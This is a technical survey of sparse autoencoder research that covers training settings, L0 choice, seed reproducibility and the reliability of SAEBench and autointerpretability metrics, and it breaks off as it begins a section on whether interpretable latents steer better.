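SAELens offers two penalties for JumpReLU SAEs. The "step" version is the L0 penalty from Google DeepMind. The "tanh" version, from Anthropic, replaces the count with a smooth curve that levels off at 1. At the default scale of 4 and with decoder directions of length 1, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the penalty and an activation of 1 adds 0.999. Decode Research gives a different set of values for each:

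| | tanh | step |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Initial threshold | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient in the example | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Penalty warm-up | Whole training run | Not set in the example |
| Extra loss for dead latents | 0.000003 | Not set in the example |
| Training tokens | No minimum given | Ideally 2 billion or more |

A researcher who switches the penalty from tanh to step and changes nothing else would have a bandwidth 200 times the one in the step example. Each setting is valid alone, so the script could run normally and produce a poor SAE. The step version's small bandwidth may also explain why it needs so many tokens, since few values fall inside such a narrow window. If L0 is not falling by the end of training, Decode Research suggests increasing the bandwidth and possibly the initial threshold.

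Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. Decode Research says the decoder's initial norm must be 1.0 for these SAEs. The usual formula for the contribution of direction d to a remainder r is (r · d)d, which is correct only if d has length 1. If r has length 4 and d points the same way with length 0.5, the formula removes 1 of the 4 instead of all of it. The threshold at which the algorithm stops also depends on the scale of the activations. Decode Research says some models and layers may need a threshold of 10 or even 50 instead of the 0.1 in its example.

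The guide also says it is often best to turn off the centring of writing weights when loading the model. Anyone who later runs GPT-2 with an SAE trained this way also has to turn centring off.

SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs, including Matryoshka ones, as JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK needs a whole batch to decide which latents are active, so SAELens replaces it with a fixed threshold that works on any number of tokens. As a result, the saved architecture doesn't show how the SAE was trained. An SAE trained as JumpReLU has a separate learned threshold for each latent, whereas a converted one has a single threshold for all of them. The converted SAE's L0 can also drift away from k on new text, because the number of latents above a fixed threshold can vary.

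### How the wrong L0 mixes concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with an L0 below that value learns the wrong concepts. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one.

They prove this for a case with two concepts. Suppose each has strength 1, the first appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE may activate only one latent per token. If this latent points along the first concept, it reconstructs that concept perfectly when it appears alone but misses the second when both appear, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the latent points halfway between the two, it reconstructs the joint tokens perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when the first concept appears alone, so the average falls to 0.2 and training favours the mixed latent.

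They then generated data from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with three values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the concepts exactly. With 18, it mixed some concepts but still learned many correctly, and with 5, every latent was a mixture. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that they built from the true concepts and limited to the same L0. Researchers often compare architectures by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct SAE would look worse on such a plot.

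What an SAE learns also depends on how L0 changes during training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct concepts. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The experiments on real models used SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with 500 million tokens each. Performance on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial experiments, because nobody knows the true concepts in these models and the study covered only a few layers. It is still a good reason to try higher L0 values before blaming an architecture for poor latents.

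L0 also interacts with the choice of activation function and with width. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent helps, because one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The correct L0 also depends on width. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the same 50 artificial concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6. Researchers who compare several widths at one L0 could therefore mistake the effect of a wrong L0 for an effect of width.

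### Hedging in narrow SAEs, absorption in wide ones

An SAE can also mix concepts because it has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. If two concepts are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including part of the other concept.

Absorption is a different fault, in which both concepts have latents but the general one fails to activate when the specific one does. For example, a latent for US cities might be inactive on "New York" and "Detroit" because those cities have their own latents. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

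To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of it, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that belong to the new latents. The hedging score measures how far the old decoder directions changed along the new ones, minus how far they changed along random directions. Hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it did not reach zero at any width tested, from 128 to 65,536. Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had only a minor effect.

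In an artificial test with a single latent, the effect of the L1 coefficient depended on how the concepts were correlated. When the correlation was positive, the latent hedged at a coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. Raising the coefficient did not help when the correlation was negative, because subtracting part of the second concept does not make the latent active more often. A researcher who tested only positively correlated concepts would conclude that a stronger penalty prevents hedging.

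Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner levels act like narrow SAEs, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption against hedging by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. They used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward. A multiplier of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. With ten seeds per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 worked best on three metrics. At that setting, the innermost level has a weight of about 0.32.

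Results on another metric, which tests whether removing latents can remove a misleading correlation, improved at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why results on a closely related metric were best at 0.75. The best multiplier therefore depends partly on the metric a researcher uses to choose it.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors gave the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

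In one comparison, SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Latents that appeared in only one SAE had lower autointerpretability scores on average, but some had very clear descriptions. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same latent.

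How much the seed matters depends on the other options. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more latents or a larger k, and more overlap with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs, so their results and the 42% can both be correct.

Training SAEs from the same seed can also make their latents match. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another study found matching latents in neighbouring layers of these models, and the match probably depended in part on the SAEs' shared initial weights.

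### How much text an SAE needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four architectures on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million reference at 25 million, and several other scores showed no steady improvement with more data. The latents themselves were much less settled. For Gemma 2 2B, the share that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule was:

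| Activations | ReLU | BatchTopK | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% | 26.2 |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% | 24.2 |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% | 18.4 |

Data and architecture interact here, since a tenfold increase in data added 19 points for ReLU and 27 for BatchTopK. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the SAEs also differed in sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs had a k of 80 or 160, while one ReLU SAE, with the weakest penalty and 16,384 latents, had an L0 of about 1,290 after full training. The same penalty gave an L0 of 1,400 with 5 million activations, so sparsity varied with the amount of data even at a fixed coefficient.

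The effect of data may also include an effect of training length. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of optimisation steps fixed, but they also say they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the full run. If the small runs were that short, their low overlap could come partly from unfinished training.

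The runs may also have shared their initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with independent seeds. Overlap between independently initialised SAEs could therefore be lower than these figures.

The choice of activations matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point selection, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point selection gave higher autointerpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but random sampling preserved reconstruction better. At 5 million activations from Gemma, the vectors chosen by farthest-point selection were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream, so the two SAEs learned from quite different data.

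### Results that change little

Some conclusions hold when settings change. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on how much each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 contributes to the output. They varied the L1 penalty, activation threshold, dictionary size, seed, encoder size and a constraint that keeps the dictionary positive. Different seeds gave nearly identical results, and the L1 penalty had little effect between 0 and 0.01.

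Results got worse at some extremes, such as when the dictionary was no larger than the number of channels or the encoder was too small. Reconstruction was also worse at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5, although 0.9 was the baseline setting. Melander and colleagues changed one option at a time, so they could not detect interactions between options. To compare SAEs, they summed all the dictionary entries that correlated with an image class. Two SAEs could therefore divide a class among their entries differently and still have the same total.

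A similar distinction between groups and single latents may explain some of the seed results in language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents appeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

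Removing unstable latents also affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable latents differed between seeds, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Different SAEs seem to divide this region along different directions, so a claim about the region could hold across seeds even if a claim about one of its latents does not.

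### Attempts to make SAEs repeatable

Gerasimov and colleagues used this finding to build more stable SAEs. They pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much of the variance in the activations as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires several training runs instead of one.

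Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the architecture instead. They prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different latents on the same token, because with some dictionaries, different sets of latents can reconstruct the activations equally well. They also prove that the dictionary and the active latents are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough, and latents that are active on the same or similar inputs have sufficiently distinct directions.

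They added three changes to a TopK SAE in turn. The first lets latents take negative values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. The second adds a loss term that pushes the directions of such latents towards right angles. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its choice of latents over five steps. They trained each version with several seeds and measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active latents, on artificial data and on activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2:

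| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Also with the new loss term | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The five-step encoder made the SAE almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data but less repeatable than plain TopK on both real models. It also had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the least stable version. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is in the optimisation. For Pythia, negative values alone gave the most stable latents, but with slightly higher reconstruction error than plain TopK (0.177 against 0.166).

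## Benchmarks and automated scores for sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction error is the easiest way to compare SAEs, but an SAE with worse latents can have a lower error. Researchers have therefore added proxy metrics that are closer to what people want from an SAE, such as how well it helps them find the latent for a known concept or remove a concept from a model. SAEBench is the standard collection of these metrics. Two studies in 2026 tested how reliable such scores are.

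### The eight metrics in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues presented SAEBench at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, with scores for over 200 SAEs. The SAEs cover seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated (which decides whether a latent is active separately from how active it is) and P-annealing (which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training). They have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. All of them trained for the same number of steps on the same amount of text, so the amount of data can't explain differences in their scores.

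| Metric | Procedure | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions | The model predicts the next token almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict where it is active | The predictions are accurate |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a known concept on only a few latents | The classifier is accurate |
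| Absorption | Look for words on which the latent for their first letter fails and other latents compensate | Few such failures |
| RAVEL | Copy some latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris | The model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |
| Unlearning | Push latents for hazardous biology to negative values | The model does worse on biology questions but not on others |
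| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then set the gender latents to zero | The classifier gets better at recognising professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set the latents for one class to zero | Only the classifier for that class gets worse |

Loss recovered compares three values of the model's prediction loss: H for the unchanged model, H* when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ when zeros replace it.

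loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

If H is 2.5, H* is 2.7 and H₀ is 10.5, the score is 7.8/8, or 97.5%. Replacing the activation with zeros is a component ablation, so the score depends on the replacement value. If using the activation's mean instead gave a loss of 6.5, the same SAE would score 3.8/4, or 95%, and its shortfall would double from 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

Several of the other metrics have an option for how many latents to use. Karvonen and colleagues report SCR and TPP mainly for 20 latents, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. On one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, SCR is 0.174 with 10 latents and 0.263 with 20. A reader who compared SCR figures from two papers without checking this setting could mistake the difference for a large improvement.

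### Where Matryoshka SAEs win

At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven architectures on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, they were the best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an SAE better for other uses.

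Matryoshka's advantage depends on at least three other options. Above an L0 of 200, it was often no better than other architectures, and wide ReLU SAEs were best at detecting a concept with a single latent. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents lowered SCR for most architectures but generally raised it for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether this was only because removing 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wider SAE, but the pattern persisted when they removed more.

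The third option is the language model. The SCR advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means SCR could be measuring the language model as well as the SAE.

The best L0 also varied by metric. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, whereas a low L0 often helped interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, and recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture train several SAEs across a range of L0 values. They also advise against combining the metrics into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

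### How much a score changes between runs

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic, so rerunning one with the same seed gives the same score and can't show how much that score depends on the seed. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin therefore scored one SAE with 65,000 latents five times, using a different seed each time.

The audit covered six evaluations, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation. It left out unlearning and absorption. These are its main results:

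| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
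| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that noise would rarely produce when each SAE is scored once. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times this, or 3.93s. Two SAEs with SCR scores of 0.17 and 0.19 are therefore too close to rank. For TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the score (0.025).

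Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin gives about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five. However, the formula in the same appendix gives about 2.3s and 1.5s, and researchers should use these larger values.

The noise also depends on the SAE. For SCR with 500 latents, the coefficient of variation was 6% on this SAE, 27% on one for GPT-2 and 3% on one for Llama 3.1 8B. A threshold from one SAE is therefore only a rough guide for another.

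RAVEL's overall score is the average of two parts. One measures how well an edit changes the intended attribute, and the other measures how well it leaves other attributes alone. The parts had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but its measured standard deviation was 0.001. The errors must nearly cancel, probably because a run that edits more strongly changes both the intended attribute and the others. The overall score is reliable, but a difference in either part needs to be about 0.07 to support a claim.

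Chanin also had to repair RAVEL's code, which was written for layers that return a tuple. A newer version of Hugging Face's library changed the output type, and the code failed with an error message, which made the problem visible.

### Scores that fall as training continues

For the next test, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with a k of 50 or 100. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score improved steadily, but SCR and TPP often got worse. This table gives the change in score per billion training tokens for the two SAEs with a k of 50:

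| Latents set to zero | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

Chanin's summary is that TPP gets worse the longer an SAE trains. At 50 or more latents, this is true of all four SAEs, but at the standard setting of 10, TPP rose for all four. SCR at 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but for neither Matryoshka SAE.

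At the 20 latents that Karvonen and colleagues used for their main SCR results, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK would grow by about 0.07 with every billion training tokens, almost entirely because BatchTopK's score falls. The size of that lead therefore depends partly on how long both SAEs are trained.

A falling score does not prove that a metric is wrong, because training may not improve an SAE in every respect. For example, absorption could get worse as an SAE learns more specific latents, which would lower a valid measure of how cleanly latents separate concepts. Artificial data give a better test because the right answer is known.

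### Testing the metrics on known concepts

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose activations are sums of 16,384 known concept directions. About two thirds of the concepts form trees in which a specific concept can be active only when its more general parent is, imitating pairs such as "dog" and "animal". The rest are independent. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five architectures at seven levels of L0. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so it could represent only about the most frequent quarter of the concepts.

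Two scores measure how well an SAE has recovered the true concepts. The first pairs latents with concepts and averages the cosine similarity between their directions. The second, F1, measures whether each latent is active on the same inputs as its concept. As L0 rises, the cosine similarity generally stays the same or improves, but F1 falls in four of the five architectures because latents become active when their concepts are absent. The two scores can therefore rank the same SAEs differently, even when the true concepts are known.

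Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and calculated the rank correlation of each with both measures of truth:

| Metric | Correlation with directions | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing of single concepts, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing of combined concepts, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
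| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing is valid under Chanin's lenient rule, which requires a metric to track at least one of the two measures. However, its scores can be too close to the maximum to distinguish between SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

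No TPP setting gives a score that both rises during training and is related to the true directions. With 10 latents, the score rises but is unrelated to them, and with 500 it is related but falls. SCR does better at 10 latents, but a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true concepts scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on it. This failure is serious because it doesn't depend on any assumption about training.

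SCR's results also depend on options inside the test. Its correlation with the true directions was 0.79 when its classifier trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. When Chanin changed how often concepts occurred or how much their strength varied, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed, so chance may explain part of the range.

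Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka won. The remaining evidence for Matryoshka would then come from sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, and the audit did not test absorption.

### Metrics that ignore the decoder

In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE so that each latent wrote a direction belonging to another latent. The shuffled SAE is useless for reconstructing or editing activations. Its sparse probing score was 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE, and its sae-probes and automated interpretability scores were unchanged. These three metrics use only the encoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and its SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero.

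The most repeatable metric in the audit, sae-probes, cannot detect a broken decoder, but both metrics that Chanin rejects can. A researcher who wants to edit a model with an SAE needs at least one metric that uses the decoder, and RAVEL's overall score has the best record of the three.

An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.744 on sparse probing and 0.694 on automated interpretability. These are the baselines for other scores. An interpretability score of 0.79, for example, is only about 0.10 above the random SAE's.

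To save computing time, Chanin ran these checks with a reduced configuration, which used one SCR dataset instead of two. The intact SAE scored 0.208 on SCR in this configuration and 0.287 in the full one. The difference is about twice what noise would explain, and it comes entirely from the test, because the SAE was the same.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most papers compare an architecture with a small variation of it. To imitate this, Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested widths each training step used, from one to four. Each kind had three training seeds. SAEBench gave 34 scores for each SAE, since many metrics have several settings.

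For each score, Chanin divided the variance into parts due to the kind of SAE, the training seed and the checkpoint. In simulations of pure noise, the kind of SAE accounted for more than 20% of the variance less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed this mark:

| Score | Share of variance due to the kind of SAE |
|---|---|
| Fraction of latents that are ever active | 78% |
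| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
| Mean squared error | 39% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% |
| RAVEL, overall score | 25% |

Three of the seven measure reconstruction in slightly different ways, so they are not independent successes. The sae-probes result is also fragile, because its scores with 2, 10 and 16 latents fell short.

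For nine of the 34 scores, the best SAE differed with each training seed. If the best SAE were chosen at random, this would happen for about 38% of the scores, or roughly 13, so Chanin treats the result as an illustration and relies on the variance shares.

The training seed often mattered more than the option under study. For SCR with 20 latents, the seed accounted for 68% of the variance and the kind of SAE for 15%. The minimum reliable differences in the earlier table do not include this source of variation, because they come from rescoring a single trained SAE. A researcher can use them to show that one particular SAE scores better than another, but has to train several SAEs of each kind to show that an architecture is better.

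The rankings from different metrics also differed more when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four SAEs with different architectures and k, but 0.08 for the four similar ones. In the similar group, the correlation between sparse probing with 1 latent and with 10 latents was −0.4. With only four SAEs in each group, any single correlation is weak evidence, but the averages cover many pairs of metrics. If a small change to an architecture improves one metric, there is little reason to expect it to improve another.

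### How a language model scores a latent

An autointerpretability score has more steps than the other metrics, and each step has options. A typical pipeline works like this:

1. Run the model and SAE on a collection of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Select some latents to score, often at random.
3. For each latent, choose examples of text that activate it.
4. Give the examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "algebraic equations and variable assignments".
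5. Give the description and some test texts to a second language model, the scorer, which predicts where the latent is active.
6. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Karvonen and colleagues test the scorer on a mix of random texts and texts that activate the latent to different degrees, and report its accuracy. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues compared four other ways to do the last two steps. In simulation, the scorer estimates how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values. In detection, the scorer decides which of 20 texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. For purity, it rates how clearly each text expresses the description, and the score measures whether the texts with the highest activations are ones that express it.

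The study varied four choices in the pipeline: the text collection (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code), the random draw of examples (five draws of 10 from the 100 strongest), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). It also compared three sparse autoencoder architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU). The experiments covered one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and most used about 250 latents. Gemini Flash was the only scorer.

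| Model and metric | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
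| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they leave out differences between latents. A share of 50% is half of the variance from these five sources, but less than half of the total variation in the scores.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices cause more variance than architecture for every metric and both models. They propose that researchers repeat the scoring with several draws, distrust any metric with an ICC below 0.5, and follow a minimum reporting checklist. None of their own metrics reached 0.5 across draws. Simulation and detection were reliable when the wording changed, with ICCs of 0.82 to 0.93. Detection was also fairly reliable when the explainer changed, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85, but fuzzing was unreliable in every test.

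### Does the pipeline matter more than the architecture?

The comparison sets the sum of four sources of variance against architecture alone, which favours the conclusion. Even so, in most rows the largest single pipeline choice accounts for far more variance than architecture does. The exception is detection on Apertus, where architecture accounts for more than the explainer or the wording and nearly as much as the draw.

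Variance shares also depend on which settings a researcher includes. Three architectures are too few to estimate how much architectures differ in general, and a dataset of computer code is very different from the Pile. If the study had used only general web text but all seven SAEBench architectures, the share for text would probably have been smaller and the share for architecture might have been larger.

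Some of the variance between text collections may also be real, because a latent can be specific to one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were unstable even between two similar collections, the Pile and C4. They report that the overlap between the ten best latents on each was 0.68 times chance on both models. But in their full results, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of collections on Pythia, and the average on Apertus is 0.97, so it is unclear how the Pile and C4 compare on their own.

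Even without the text column, the other three choices account for more of the variance than architecture does. On Pythia, they account for 39% to 77%, depending on the metric, compared with at most 2% for architecture. The gap is smallest for detection on Apertus, where they account for 39% and architecture for 15%. The conclusion therefore holds even if every difference between text collections is real.

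The study's architecture column also reflects differences in width, training length and sparsity, which could either exaggerate or hide the effect of architecture itself. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE had 51,200 latents and the other two had 65,536, and the three trained for 140,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. The reported sparsity implies an L0 of about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE and 160 for the others.

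On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had a mean detection score of 0.700 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.619. Van der Ben and colleagues also call all the differences between architectures on this model small, but this one is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium to large. The same BatchTopK SAE scored 0.694 in the experiment on text collections and 0.617 in the one on explainers, a gap almost as large as the one between architectures, although both runs used the Pile and Gemini Flash. With about 250 latents in each run, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between runs, so some unreported option probably differed.

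Finally, the statistical model has no interaction terms. If Matryoshka were better on web text and BatchTopK on code, the model could not represent that effect, and the architecture column could be near zero even though architecture mattered on each collection. The study gives strong evidence that an autointerpretability score needs a full description of its pipeline, but much weaker evidence that architectures hardly differ.

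### Stable averages and unstable latents

The two audits seem to contradict each other. Chanin found that automated interpretability was one of the more repeatable metrics, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But van der Ben and colleagues found that scores changed so much between draws that the best latents in one draw were rarely the best in another.

Much of the difference comes from averaging, because Chanin's figure is for the mean score of 1,000 latents. If each latent's score moved randomly by 0.06 between runs, the mean would move by 0.06/√1000, or about 0.002. This is roughly what Chanin measured when scoring the same 1,000 latents every time. Random changes of 0.06 in individual latents' scores therefore barely affect the comparison of two SAEs, but they can easily reorder latents whose scores are close.

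The mean detection score on Apertus stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws. But the ten best latents in different draws overlapped about as much as randomly chosen sets would (0.99 times chance).

The coarseness of the detection score probably contributes to this. The scorer gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 20 texts, 10 that activate the latent and 10 that don't, and the score is the fraction it gets right, so scores move in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between latents was also about 0.05, so most latents share a few values, and the cutoff between tenth and eleventh place probably falls within a large group of ties. More test texts per latent would give a finer ranking.

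On Pythia, simulation's mean score over all latents was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. A mean over more than 200 latents could not vary this much if each latent had its own independent draw, so averaging does not explain these results. The means on Apertus were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, which rank the draws in the same order. Purity also ranked the draws the same way on both models. Each draw must have had something in common across latents and models, perhaps because each seed picked the same positions from every latent's ranked list of examples.

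Part of the variance that van der Ben and colleagues attribute to the draw may therefore come from the five particular seeds. Their ICC for draws would also be too low, because this version of the statistic counts a shift shared by all latents as instability in each one. The finding that rankings are unstable is firmer, because a shared shift can't change the order of latents within a draw, and the ten best latents in simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance.

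In all five draws, the explainer described Pythia's latent 2208 in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations or expressions. The latent's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the description hardly changed, the variation in the simulation score must come from the later steps. Researchers therefore cannot judge a score's reliability by whether the descriptions agree.

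The two studies also varied different things. Chanin changed only the seed and kept the text collection, explainer and scorer the same, so the small standard deviation applies only within one pipeline.

### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

Some researchers care about interpretability scores because they hope that a latent with a clear meaning will also be useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six levels of L0. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents.

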